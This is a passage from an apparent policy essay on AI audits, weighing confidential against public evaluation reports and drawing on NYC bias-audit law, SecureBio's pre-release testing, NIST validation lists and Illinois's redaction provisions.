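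Rules for particular uses may still apply to these vendors. The EU Act has separate requirements for high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, but those requirements are not yet in force. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary of the results. This law shows that a government can require companies of any size to have a finished product tested by outsiders, though a bias audit does not test for hijacking. For a typical customer service agent in the United States, the main legal check on a claim about prompt injection is still the advertising rule.

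### Confidential audits and public reports

Several of these instruments keep the best evidence from the public, and there is a reasonable case for this. An auditor may need to see unfixed flaws, records of customers' conversations or the exact rules of a filter. A developer that expected all of this to be published would show the auditor less, which would make the audit worse.

The public still needs enough information to judge how good the audit was. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra's biological capabilities before its release and, NPR reports, followed the AEF-1 standard by disclosing the test conditions. SecureBio received four of the five business days OpenAI had agreed to, while the standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Only OpenAI and SecureBio would have known to give the result less weight if the report had been confidential. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI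 researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. Publishing the conditions puts some pressure on companies to offer better ones.

Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the US government reviews frontier models through a voluntary framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of AI policy advocates, urged President Trump to release the framework, which the government had kept confidential. Without access to it, outsiders who learn that a model was reviewed can't tell which safeguards the review covered.

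Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, proposes that CAISI publish some of its evaluations while others stay classified. The usual objection is that publishing a test tells attackers what to avoid. Taylor replies that cryptographers settled this question long ago, since the algorithms that protect federal computer systems are public. He helped set up the federal AI safety effort and now runs a company that develops AI with verifiable results, so he has both experience and a commercial interest.

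His comparison works well for test methods but less well for attacks. A good encryption algorithm stays secure when everybody knows how it works, because only the key has to be secret, but nobody has shown that a model stays secure when attackers know which prompts defeat it.

Taylor's other example is more useful. Since 1995, NIST has run a scheme in which laboratories test encryption products against public requirements, and federal agencies buy products that pass. NIST's public list identifies the validated version of each product. Agencies could require similar evidence before they buy an agent. A public list could give the agent's version and settings, the number of attacks attempted and their success rate, without including any working attacks. It would cover vendors such as HubSpot if they wanted federal customers.

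Illinois's compromise between secrecy and publication lets the developer control the redactions. The developer may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. If an auditor found that a filter had been off for three weeks, the developer could redact the details on cybersecurity grounds. The Act doesn't give the auditor a right to dispute this publicly, although METR can do so at Anthropic.

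Under the Act, even the attorney general is entitled only to the redacted report, but Brundage and colleagues want some regulators to receive the full one. Illinois could entitle the attorney general to the full report without making any secrets public, because the Act already exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests.
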